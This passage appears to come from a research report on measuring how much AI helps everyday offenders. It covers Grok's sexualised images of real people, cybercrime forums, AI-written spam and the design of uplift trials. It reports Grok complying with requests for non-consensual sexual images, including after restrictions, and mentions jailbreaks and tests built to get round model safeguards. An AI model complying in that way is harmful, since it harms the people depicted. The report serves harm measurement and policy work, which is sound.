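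The strictest count came after the restrictions. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined 50,041 public conversations in which Grok produced an image. They counted a case only if the user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526 of them.

| Count | Period | Share sexualised | Estimated number | Per hour |
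|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53% | none | none |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 65% | 3.0 million | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues (women only) | 31 December to 8 January | at least 41% | 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | 85% | about 160,000 | 6,700 |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 2.9% to 3.1% | none | none |

The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million differ largely because the researchers counted different groups of people. Newswav reports that almost two million of the CCDH's images showed women, which is close to the New York Times estimate. Oh found the highest share but the fewest images per hour. If her 85% applies to the same day, she saw about 7,900 images an hour, while the New York Times total implies an average of 20,400. Either that day was unusually quiet or her collection missed many images.

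Incomplete collection can make estimates much too low. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, cites a "conservative" estimate by the AI detection company Copyleaks of about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. The CCDH's average was about 190 a minute. Copyleaks counted only images in the stream it observed and did not scale up to everything Grok posted.

Sampling error is small for the CCDH's main estimate. The sample of 20,000 images contained 12,995 sexualised ones, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The interval for images of children is proportionally much wider, roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because the estimate of 23,338 is based on only 101 images in the sample. Vergnolle overstates this finding by writing that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure is in the middle of the range, and the CCDH's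 definition includes swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

### Before, during and after

Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then on, about 14 times as many. The true jump was probably larger because the surge had begun before the first period ended. The CCDH's total of 4.6 million starts two days earlier than the New York Times total, so the difference between them suggests that Grok posted about 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December. Subtracting those leaves:

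(312,000 − 200,000) ÷ 7 days ≈ 16,000 images a day

Subtracting rounded totals gives a rough estimate that output rose from 16,000 images a day to about 100,000 on 29 and 30 December, and then to nearly 490,000.

The obvious explanation is that the tool was easier to use. Fontana and colleagues describe how someone who wanted a fake nude used to have to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere, while on X a single reply did all of this. But if the feature launched on 24 December, it was available for several days before use took off, which suggests that people also had to see others using it. The biggest jump coincided with Musk's bikini picture, and news coverage followed. The comparison can't separate the effect of the feature from the effect of the publicity.

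Nobody has published a daily total for the weeks after the restrictions, but AI Forensics provides two useful figures. Verified users, who mostly pay for X, had made 22% of the images before the paywall and made virtually all of them afterwards. The share of images with people in minimal attire also fell, from around half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. If verified users kept making as many images as before, the number showing minimal attire would have fallen to less than:

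0.22 × (10% ÷ 50%) ≈ 4% of its earlier level

That would still be several thousand a day. Most of the fall came before X announced its ban on revealing clothing, so the announcement can't explain it. X may have changed Grok's safeguards earlier without saying so, or people may have lost interest after two weeks.

Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition than the one behind the 65% figure, so their 3% doesn't show that the share of sexualised images fell from 65% to 3%. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say that they cannot tell whether abuse went up or down. Their study does show that abuse continued, with cases throughout the five weeks and in more than 6% of image conversations on one day.

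### New images or the same ones elsewhere

Tools for undressing people in photos, often called "nudify" services, were easy to find before Grok offered the same thing. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a count of 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could do it. Some of Grok's users would presumably have used one of these apps instead, and for them Grok added little except an audience on X.

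Most of the public images were almost certainly additional. Oh found that the other five leading websites for such content averaged 79 new images an hour, while Grok posted 6,700. Even if each of the five averaged 79, Grok posted 17 times their combined total, so the images could have moved from those sites only if the sites had been posting far more in December. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced that many sexualised images of women in about five hours, though a picture of someone in a bikini is usually much less explicit than a pornographic video.

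These comparisons leave out the images people made privately with nudify apps, which nobody has counted. Figures for the apps' use in December and January would show whether they lost customers to Grok. Without those figures, the share of images that would have existed anyway is unknown.

It is also hard to measure how much of this activity the restrictions moved away from X. They applied to Grok's public account, while its separate app and website kept producing sexual images. Nine reporters tested the chatbot after the restrictions took effect for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), sometimes stating that the person in the photo had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*,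 while OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused similar ones. This is strong evidence that people could move from the public account to the private chatbot, but it doesn't show how many did.

People also made many of these images outside X. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) found 24,105 sexual fakes on one board of the anonymous forum 4chan between 27 January and 8 March, or nearly 600 a day. The makers mostly used open models, which X's restrictions don't affect. Because the data begin after the restrictions, they can't show whether anyone moved there from X.

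The best evidence on displacement comes from the closure of MrDeepFakes in May 2025, a week after the US House passed the Take It Down Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared activity in the deepfake sections of three other sites with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend before the closure. After it, one site's deepfake section had 737 more posts a week than its control. 4chan's request board, where most threads ask for fakes, had about 3,300 more a week than its control.

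Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret this mainly as displacement, but the total seems to have grown too. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so even the smaller of those two increases was more than five times that average. The timing is less clear, because activity on the first site began to rise before the closure and an outage interrupted 4chan in April.

People who used Grok may have been less persistent than MrDeepFakes members. Someone who joined a trend with a single reply might not look for another tool once that stopped working, while a committed user probably would. In Fontana and colleagues' data, 80% of the 839 users behind confirmed cases appeared only once, but the 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases and nine users for 20%. The restrictions may therefore have stopped many people but pushed those who made the most images to other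 tools.

### Victims, offenders and the law

None of the counts shows how many people are in the images. Maddie, a 23-year-old student, told Bloomberg (in an interview carried by The Star) that two strangers had altered the same photo of her in turn, so she accounted for at least two images. MrDeepFakes had about 11 videos for each person depicted. At that rate, 1.8 million images would show about 160,000 women, but the ratio on X could be very different.

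The large counts also don't show whether the people pictured consented. The CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests, according to Particle.news, so its total could include people who edited their own pictures or whose original photo already showed them in a bikini. Such cases are probably a small minority. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok for any purpose were under someone else's post, and the user claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of Fontana and colleagues' 1,526 cases.

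We know even less about whether offenders knew their victims. Public figures appeared in only 6% of Bouchaud's images. Fontana and colleagues classed 23% of the people in their cases as private individuals, but the AI model that assigned these roles was right only 52% of the time. A private individual can also be a stranger, as Maddie was to the two users who altered her photo. By contrast, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that people on 4chan often described their targets as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. Copyleaks' *Nonconsensual Image Manipulation via Grok Continues* describes a user who in one day made about 50 sexualised images of women in workplace settings and tagged one of the women, who has since deleted her account.

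Whether an image was illegal depended on both its content and the country. In Britain, the new Data Act makes it a crime to create or share a non-consensual deepfake, according to SpaceDaily. The EU rule quoted by AI Forensics is narrower, covering only fakes that appear to show someone engaged in sexual activity and that the offender has made available to many people. An image of a woman in a bikini counts as sexualised under the CCDH's definition but might not qualify under the EU rule, so the 3 million figure is not a count of crimes.

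### Why outsiders could count them

Researchers could make these estimates because one account posted every image publicly, with a date, and an analytics company could supply the total. There is no comparable public record for fraud or stalking. Scammers message each victim privately, through many services, and neither the victim nor the phone company can reliably tell which messages AI wrote. A stalker's conversations with a chatbot are visible only to the stalker and the company that runs the chatbot.

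Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under the Digital Services Act in late 2025, but X refused. They instead used ten accounts of their own to read Grok's public replies at random times each day. This sample let them estimate how common the abuse was among image conversations, but without the total number of images they couldn't estimate how many abusive images Grok made.

The restrictions also made counting harder. No count in the table includes images made in the Grok app, so published counts would fall if people switched from X to the app, even if they made just as many images as before. The victim may be better off after such a switch, because strangers no longer see the picture under her own post, but she is also less likely to find out that it exists. Any evaluation of the EU's ban will have the same counting problem, since most nudify apps deliver their pictures privately and only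 the companies know how many they make.

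## What offenders say on underground forums

Some fraudsters discuss their work openly on underground forums, although fraud leaves no public record like Grok's replies on X. Forum members trade hacking tools, scam methods and stolen accounts, and complain when something doesn't work. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched these conversations for signs that AI had changed cybercrime. They found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption, and they sum up their advice to police and policymakers as "don't panic".

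### From 100 million posts to 3,203 threads

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat channel posts going back over 15 years. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept every thread that contained at least one of them. They then dropped threads that began before November 2022, leaving 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. Many of these probably have little to do with AI, since a single use of the word "model" was enough to include a thread.

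Two researchers closely read 3,203 of the threads. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that software had identified. An AI model picked the remaining 2,603, mostly because they seemed to be about "vibe coding", describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

About four-fifths of the closely read threads were therefore chosen because they seemed to be about programming. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that these threads alone would have been "wholly misleading", and that the other two samples included uses of AI that did not appear in them. The evidence on fraud and harassment comes largely from those smaller samples and the extra reading, so it rests on fewer threads than the total suggests.

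### Compared with a ready-made script

Beginners on these forums can buy or download working code, website templates and fraud scripts, and AI added little to what they could already do. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices had used chatbots without safeguards to learn cybercrime or build working tools. People who could already program saved time with ordinary chatbots, though many of their success stories were about day jobs and hobbies.

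Forum members often asked for free access to chatbots sold specifically for crime, but rarely described doing anything useful with them. People who said they had developed one of these chatbots announced that they were closing it and admitted that it was just ChatGPT without the restrictions. Most of the AI use that Hughes and colleagues found involved mainstream products.

Forum members adopted AI most in schemes that earned very little per attempt and had relied on automation for years. They ran social media bots, sold AI-written e-books, and filled websites with AI text to climb Google's rankings and collect advertising money. Few of these schemes had individual victims. The main exceptions were romance scams and "eWhoring", in which someone poses as a woman to sell sexual images or conversation.

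In early 2025 one seller said that answering customers with a cloned voice made them more trusting, and described occasionally holding a deepfake video call when someone wanted proof. Another member warned that customers can tell an account is automated when they ask it a complicated question. Most posts about voice clones and deepfakes, however, discussed news stories, so the forums provide almost no information about distress scams.

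AI may have made romance scams harder. Scammers complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots for company, and that automated messages had made the rest more suspicious. One forum member advised another, who worked with a real woman, to advertise this and charge more. If AI makes targets warier, scams could succeed less often, even for scammers who don't use AI.

Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to 10 July 2026. By then, forum members had widely adopted Claude for programming, but beginners still struggled with it. People often announced a finished AI-built project, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. This update adds little about scams, because an AI model that searched mainly for discussions of coding had flagged 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read.

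### Skill and cashing out

Hughes and colleagues explain the weak effect by comparing cybercriminals to small technology start-ups. Most cybercriminals copy or buy what they need, so technical skill rarely limits how much they earn. They spend more effort on logistics, such as managing customers, keeping platforms from banning their accounts, and cashing out (turning stolen money into money they can safely spend).

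Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster persuades 10 people a month to pay, and the bank accounts he controls can take 12 payments before the banks close them. If AI triples the number he persuades to 30, he can still collect from only 12, so his takings rise by just 20%.

AI could also help with logistics. Hughes and colleagues expected this to be a promising use but found almost no discussion of AI agents that run the business side of cybercrime. They argue that if such agents worked well, forum members would be selling them or sharing guides. This inference is reasonable because the community makes money from selling methods, but they also concede that people with an effective method may keep quiet about it.

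Their interpretation of another topic weakens the argument further. Threads about automating articles with AI peaked early and then steadily declined, which they interpret as a possible sign that the method had matured and was working. If people can stop discussing a method because it works, a lack of discussion is weaker evidence that AI has failed in other areas.

The bottleneck argument applies poorly to crimes that aren't about money. A stalker has nothing to cash out, and a fake nude can harm someone as soon as other people see it. Skill may be a real barrier here. In 2023 one forum member was selling AI-made nude images of any woman a customer chose, at $1 each or $40 for 50. Hughes and colleagues take such services as a sign that safeguards kept unskilled people from making the images themselves. Grok removed that barrier on X, and the number of images rose sharply. The researchers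 consider harassment a more urgent concern than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

They also suggest tracking the price of these images to measure how well safeguards work. Prices are visible even when the images are not, but a price can also fall because more sellers have entered the market.

Forum posts also suggest that safeguards slow offenders down. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions) were hard to find and stopped working within a week or even days. Some switched to running open models on their own computers, though these models were slower and less capable. The complaints don't show how many offenders gave up.

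### Offenders who don't post

Hughes and colleagues studied people who look for a criminal community, and most offenders who know their victims probably never look for one. A son who steals from his mother with her own bank card has no reason to join a hacking forum, and neither does a carer who pressures an older man for money or a man who harasses his former wife.

The finding that beginners gain little from chatbots may not apply to carers who defraud older people. Beginners on a forum already have ready-made scripts and experienced members to ask. A carer has neither, so a chatbot could add more.

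Organised scam companies are missing from the forums for a different reason, since they gain nothing by publishing their methods. Hughes and colleagues say their data offer little direct insight into AI-assisted fraud against consumers and companies, which more professional groups seem to commit. But in the interviews with scam-compound workers, every insider asked about AI used ChatGPT daily.

### Half of all spam

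Researchers can measure AI adoption from emails without relying on what offenders choose to discuss. For *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the email security company Barracuda worked with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago on messages from February 2022 to April 2025. They assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release, and used the number of those that their detector labelled as AI-written to estimate how often it mistook human writing for AI writing.

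By April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the attempts at business email compromise, a fraud aimed largely at companies. The gap fits the forum evidence that AI spreads first where people send messages in bulk. It could also arise because these fraud emails are often short, which gives a detector less text to analyze.

Neither percentage measures uplift. If spammers used AI only to replace their own writing, they would send as many emails as before. If they kept writing as many emails themselves and added the AI-written ones on top, the total would roughly double:

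1 ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 2.04

A 51% share fits both cases and doesn't show whether recipients were more likely to respond. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that attackers mainly use AI to improve their emails rather than to change their strategy.

The sample includes only emails that Barracuda caught, so the study misses any that AI helped get past its filters. Much spam is also just unwanted advertising rather than fraud. And the method assumes that people still write as they did in 2022. If they have since picked up the style of chatbots, the detector will mistake more human writing for AI.

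### Accounts that AI companies closed

AI companies can see activity that doesn't appear on the forums, because some professional scammers use their products. OpenAI reports that, besides writing messages, the operators of the fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia used ChatGPT to analyse their accounts, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and produce daily reports estimating how much they could still take from each victim. Hughes and colleagues thought AI might help with this kind of logistical work but rarely saw it used that way on the forums.

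Another network targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its members posed as lawyers who could recover the money for a fee, and used ChatGPT to make a fake bar association card and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking outside help. They most often asked ChatGPT to translate. The FBI has warned that this scam particularly targets older people.

OpenAI thinks the dating agency was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It bases this mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which it couldn't verify, and scam centre staff may exaggerate their results to please a supervisor. OpenAI also says targeted advertising was a key reason people responded, and that how a scam reaches its targets matters a great deal however much AI it uses.

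Published cases also depend on what companies notice and choose to report. OpenAI began investigating one Cambodian operation after a tip from WhatsApp. The networks in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. A group of linked accounts that produces scam messages all day is much easier to spot than one man who plans to defraud his aunt and asks for help with a letter to her.

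Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) tries to measure how much AI helps offenders, but a company sees only offenders who used its model and has to guess what they could have done without it. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical. One case involves a network of fake dating apps. Scams and fraud get about four pages, compared with 37 for hacking.

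OpenAI also claims that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This ratio can't show whether AI prevents more fraud than it causes, because one scammer can send the same message to thousands of people, and OpenAI can't easily recognise a scammer's requests when they look innocent.

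### A rise in AI-assisted hacking

The strongest recent sign of faster adoption concerns hacking, not crimes against individuals. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 22 September 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

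The warning appeared in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, an NCSC blog post for organisations. Attackers had combined security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to the NCSC, the weaknesses they exploited weren't new, and the tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It also made them noisy and so easy to detect, which may account for some of the recorded rise.

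Hughes and colleagues found no evidence of major disruption in hacking up to mid-2026. The two accounts are compatible because the rise began after their data ended, but the warning shows how quickly a finding from the forums can go out of date. The warning also describes something close to what the researchers call a "crime-gang-in-a-box", a package that automates much of the work for a single offender. They had seen only faint signs of this in their data.

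A similar package for scams would face obstacles that hacking software doesn't. A program can search thousands of systems for a forgotten password without anyone's cooperation, but a distress scam works only if a frightened person agrees to pay and the fraudster can collect the money. Hacking could still make such scams easier, because stolen customer records can include a grandmother's phone number and sometimes her relatives' names.

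## How methods built for catastrophic misuse fit these crimes

Forum posts and complaint forms record crimes only after they happen. For AI-assisted biological weapons, that would be too late, so researchers have developed methods for estimating uplift in advance, which they also apply to hacking. They start with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what he wants and which steps he has to complete. In a human uplift study, they ask novices to attempt some of those steps and randomly choose who may use AI. An AI company then compares the evidence with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has committed to stronger safeguards.

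Parts of this method would work well for fraud and stalking, but its designers had rare and technically difficult crimes in mind.

### Two biology studies with different answers

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested novices in a physical laboratory, in the largest and longest trial of its kind. The main outcome was whether they completed a series of tasks modelled on reverse genetics, a technique for making viruses from copies of their genetic material. Access to chatbots did not raise the share who completed the series, but so few people in either group did so that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with chatbots needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells, which was one of the tasks.

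Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Laboratory work depends on skills such as keeping cultures sterile and telling whether cells look healthy, and the researchers suggest that a demonstration may teach these better than text does.

AI made a much bigger difference when the work took place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with ordinary internet access got about 5% of biology problems right, while novices who also had AI models got over 17% right. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number appears to be a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4:

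17% ÷ 5% = 3.4

AI helped most on one coding task, where the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without it. It gave no advantage on a long-form virology test.

These results are compatible because a correct answer is only part of finishing a practical job. The same limit applies to AISI's fraud test.

### Thresholds that a perfect scam would not reach

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

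| Threshold | What the model can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon" | Mythos 5.1 reached it |
| CB-2 | Take the place of the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Mythos 5.1 fell short |
| Critical (cybersecurity) | Find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step" | GPT-6 Astra reached it |

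A model that made every fake distress call succeed would not reach any of Anthropic's or OpenAI's risk thresholds. Anthropic describes the policy behind its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds as its framework for "the most serious, catastrophic risks". The threshold changes it made for its *Risk Report* (2026) concerned automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and as High, a lower level, for the other two, according to its assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

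The thresholds also don't add up harm across many offenders. CB-1 concerns what a model lets one person do with a weapon, so even $20 billion of small thefts a year would not reach it.

Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation is probably the closest to a fraud threshold. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and it scored in the range associated with the threshold's second tier. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Squire's test of furniture scams has the same weakness. Influence campaigns also differ from romance scams in that they try to sway a large audience rather than win over one person.

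Reaching a threshold leads to safeguards that suit biology and hacking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong protections in those two fields for all Fable users, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply for access to Mythos. Restricting access this way works because few people need help with dangerous biology. A company couldn't limit help with affectionate texts to approved customers, because nearly everyone needs help with ordinary messages.

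### What a refusal rate measures

For everyday crimes, companies mostly publish how often a model refuses a harmful request or answers it safely. *Section 8*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that broke the rules, compared with 99.24% for Claude Opus 4.6. That is about 22 harmful responses per 1,000 such requests, up from about 8. These are overall rates, so they don't show how either model handles fraud or stalking.

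Several system cards describe such requests in words rather than numbers. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-message tests of tracking and surveillance, and judged the model's overall safety performance comparable to its predecessor's. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when users ask it to carry out tasks that involve fraud.

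Refusal rates don't measure uplift because they have no baseline for what an offender could do without the model. Suppose a chatbot refuses 98% of requests for a home address and a people-search site sells the same address for $3. If the company removed the safeguard, the refusal rate would fall to zero, but a determined stalker would save only $3 and a few minutes. A model could also refuse 98% of requests and still do great harm if the other 2% gave offenders something they couldn't get elsewhere.

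A refusal rate can also change without any change in what the model knows. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers tests of one model with different safeguards. An early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

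Results also depend on which requests are tested. OpenAI built its main set around cases that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It also runs these tests without the additional safeguards that protect its products. How an offender reaches the model can affect its responses too. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, which adds safety instructions, than through direct access without them.

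An offender can also try again. On a set of hacking requests designed to get round safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse a reworded version too. OpenAI has a stricter test that a model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help across a whole series of attacks.

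A model with a perfect score would still give fraudsters much of the help they get now, because OpenAI counts a response as safe if its policies don't forbid it, and translating a scammer's friendly message doesn't violate them.

Companies also publish reports on misuse they have detected. Anthropic (2025) wrote that criminals were using AI at every stage of fraud, including analysing stolen data and creating false identities. Like refusal rates, such reports include no comparison with what people could do without AI.

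### What 16 practitioners found difficult

Human uplift studies have a control group, but it is hard to choose what that group should be given. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the experts they interviewed. Six were about biology, and seven examined worst-case misuse in some way. Some studies gave the control group basic internet search, while others gave it different software or access to human experts.

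One expert pointed out that programmers already had automatic code completion before AI assistants arrived. Similarly, the scam worker who spoke no English had used Google Translate, which is also AI, before ChatGPT. A control group with no translation software would therefore make ChatGPT look far more useful than it was to that worker.

Keeping the control group away from AI is also hard. One expert expected more cheating than in a drug trial, since anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, while patients who aren't given a drug usually can't get it. Researchers can hand out restricted laptops, or let participants admit cheating afterwards without penalty and exclude their data.

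The AI may change while a study is running. A cybersecurity expert noticed that a model had begun to refuse tasks it used to perform, though its name hadn't changed. If that happened halfway through a three-month study, the researchers would be "comparing apples and oranges". A trial of romance scams would be especially vulnerable to such changes because the relationships take weeks or months to build. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so even a study that used a fixed version could be out of date before it ended.

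Users' skill with AI affects the result just as much. One expert thought someone who had never used generative AI would show little uplift, but the same person might succeed after six months of practice. This makes it hard to choose volunteers for a study of fraud, because a carer who has just thought of stealing from a client may be a complete novice, while workers in a scam compound use ChatGPT every day.

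Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins. They also have to limit which methods the stand-ins may try. One expert said that finding no uplift for one method doesn't rule out uplift for the others. An experiment with phishing emails therefore can't show that AI is useless for phone fraud.

Paskov and colleagues argue that policy should be based on several studies with different designs. This makes sense for everyday crimes, because an experiment can isolate AI's effect on a single attempt and a survey can show whether attempts have become more common.

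### What transfers to everyday crime

A control group is the most useful thing to borrow from studies of catastrophic misuse, and the California phishing study lacked one. Fraud trials have an advantage over laboratory trials because the person who opens a scam email doesn't know who or what wrote it. A novice in a biology study knows whether she has a chatbot, and this may change how hard she tries.

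Dividing a crime into a chain of tasks also transfers well. A fraudster has to get a reply, win the victim's trust, ask for money and collect it. Measuring each step separately shows where AI helps, as it did for growing cells in the laboratory trial. It can also reveal a bottleneck, such as too few bank accounts to receive the money.

Comparing AI with experts guards against a weak baseline. The donation experiment used professional canvassers for this reason, and the 2024 phishing trial included an email written by experts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI often approached or exceeded experts' scores. A trial of romance scams could compare AI with experienced salespeople.

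### Where the method fails

CB-2 rests on the idea that a lack of rare expertise prevents people from developing new weapons. Few everyday offenders face that barrier, so a test of criminal knowledge can miss the labour that AI saves them.

A standard uplift study gives each participant the same task and records whether they succeed, so it would also miss the extra conversations that AI lets a fraudster hold in the same afternoon. Researchers can capture these by fixing the time instead of the number of attempts and counting everything a participant gets done.

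Requests that look innocent are harder to deal with. A filter for dangerous biology can look for particular techniques, but a request to make a message sound warmer could come from a scammer or a shy widower. A model has to help with such requests to be useful, and it would pass most safety tests even though it also helps scammers.

Patterns across messages are more revealing. For conversations about violence and self-harm, OpenAI tests whether Astra recognises danger that no single message reveals. OpenAI also has a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. This approach could detect someone who sends the same declaration of love to forty people. It would be less likely to catch a stalker who writes to one woman, because his messages may look much like those of anyone after a painful separation.

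Using strangers as stand-ins for attackers also works poorly for stalking. A student can imitate a novice with no laboratory training quite well, since neither knows the techniques, but a student given a woman's name and told to find her address cannot imitate her former husband. He can recognise the right address among several, so the study could underestimate what AI adds for him. He might also get the address by asking her sister, in which case the study could overestimate it.

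Uplift studies can't measure how much a chatbot encourages someone to commit a crime, because researchers tell every participant what to achieve. Researchers also can't ethically assign people who are fixated on a former partner to a flattering chatbot and see who goes to that partner's home. Simulated conversations are safer, and OpenAI's tests of self-harm and violence already use a format that would suit stalking.

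### How many people a trial would need

Attempts at everyday crimes usually fail, so studying their success rates requires large samples. Suppose that 4% of people fall for a human-written scam and 6% fall for an AI-written one. That increase would matter because a fraudster who sent the same number of messages would have 50% more victims.

To detect it, researchers need enough people that chance is unlikely to hide the difference. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% probability of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people in each group is approximately:

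n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The number 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm risk. For 4% and 6%, the calculation is:

n = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,860

The trial therefore needs about 1,900 people in each group, or 3,800 in all. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A trial with 55 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate rose from 4% to about 21%. Most small trials would miss even a 50% increase in victims caused by AI.

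Measuring the right step of a crime can sharply reduce the number of people a trial needs. In a hypothetical scam, 20% of targets reply and 2% of those who reply pay, so 0.4% of all targets pay. If AI doubles the reply rate to 40% and nothing else changes, 0.8% of targets pay. A trial that counted only payments would need more than 5,800 people in each group to detect that change, but one that counted replies would need about 80. The smaller trial could not show that the extra people who replied were as likely to pay, so a larger study would still have to check that.

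### Designs that fit better

Researchers could measure how long it takes to find someone's address. They would recruit people who agree to be looked for, including some who have recently moved, and randomly assign other volunteers to search for their current addresses using a chatbot, a people-search site or public records. They would record the minutes and money each searcher spent, whether the address was right, and how many wrong addresses the search turned up, since those can endanger other people.

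Half of the searchers in each group could also get a sheet of facts that a former partner would know, such as relatives' names and previous addresses. Comparing searchers with and without the sheet would show whether AI helps someone close to the victim more than it helps a stranger. No study of address searches has measured this difference, though the sheet is an imperfect substitute for years of living together.

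A timed trial can be fairly small because every search produces a useful number, including the slow ones. If searches differ from one another by a standard deviation of 20 minutes and AI saves 10 minutes on average, the number of searchers in each group is:

n = 2 × 7.85 × (20 ÷ 10)² ≈ 63

Searchers who failed would need a time limit and a separate count, or a chatbot that gave up quickly would look efficient.

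Volunteers for a trial of scam messages could consent months in advance, as with the test calls to grandparents. Each would receive several messages, some written by people and some by AI, with the same amount of personal detail in both. The researchers would also record how long each message took to write. To measure more than clicks, they could give every volunteer a small sum to keep, as the donation experiment did, and see whether a message persuades them to send some of it. Nobody would lose their own money, but people may be more careless with a gift than with their savings. The trial would therefore be better at measuring the difference between AI and human writing than at measuring how often people would pay a real scammer.

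Staged releases could show what happens outside an experiment. Paskov and colleagues report an expert's point that companies often can't give a new feature to everybody at once, so planning the order with researchers would take little extra effort. Comparing people who get the feature early with those who get it later is fair if server capacity or geography determines the order, but not if the company starts with the customers who most want it.

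Suppose that an image-editing tool reaches half of a company's markets in March and the rest in May. Reports of fake sexual images rise from 10 to 40 per million users in the first half, and from 10 to 15 in the second half, which doesn't have the tool yet. The estimated effect is:

(40 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 25 reports per million users

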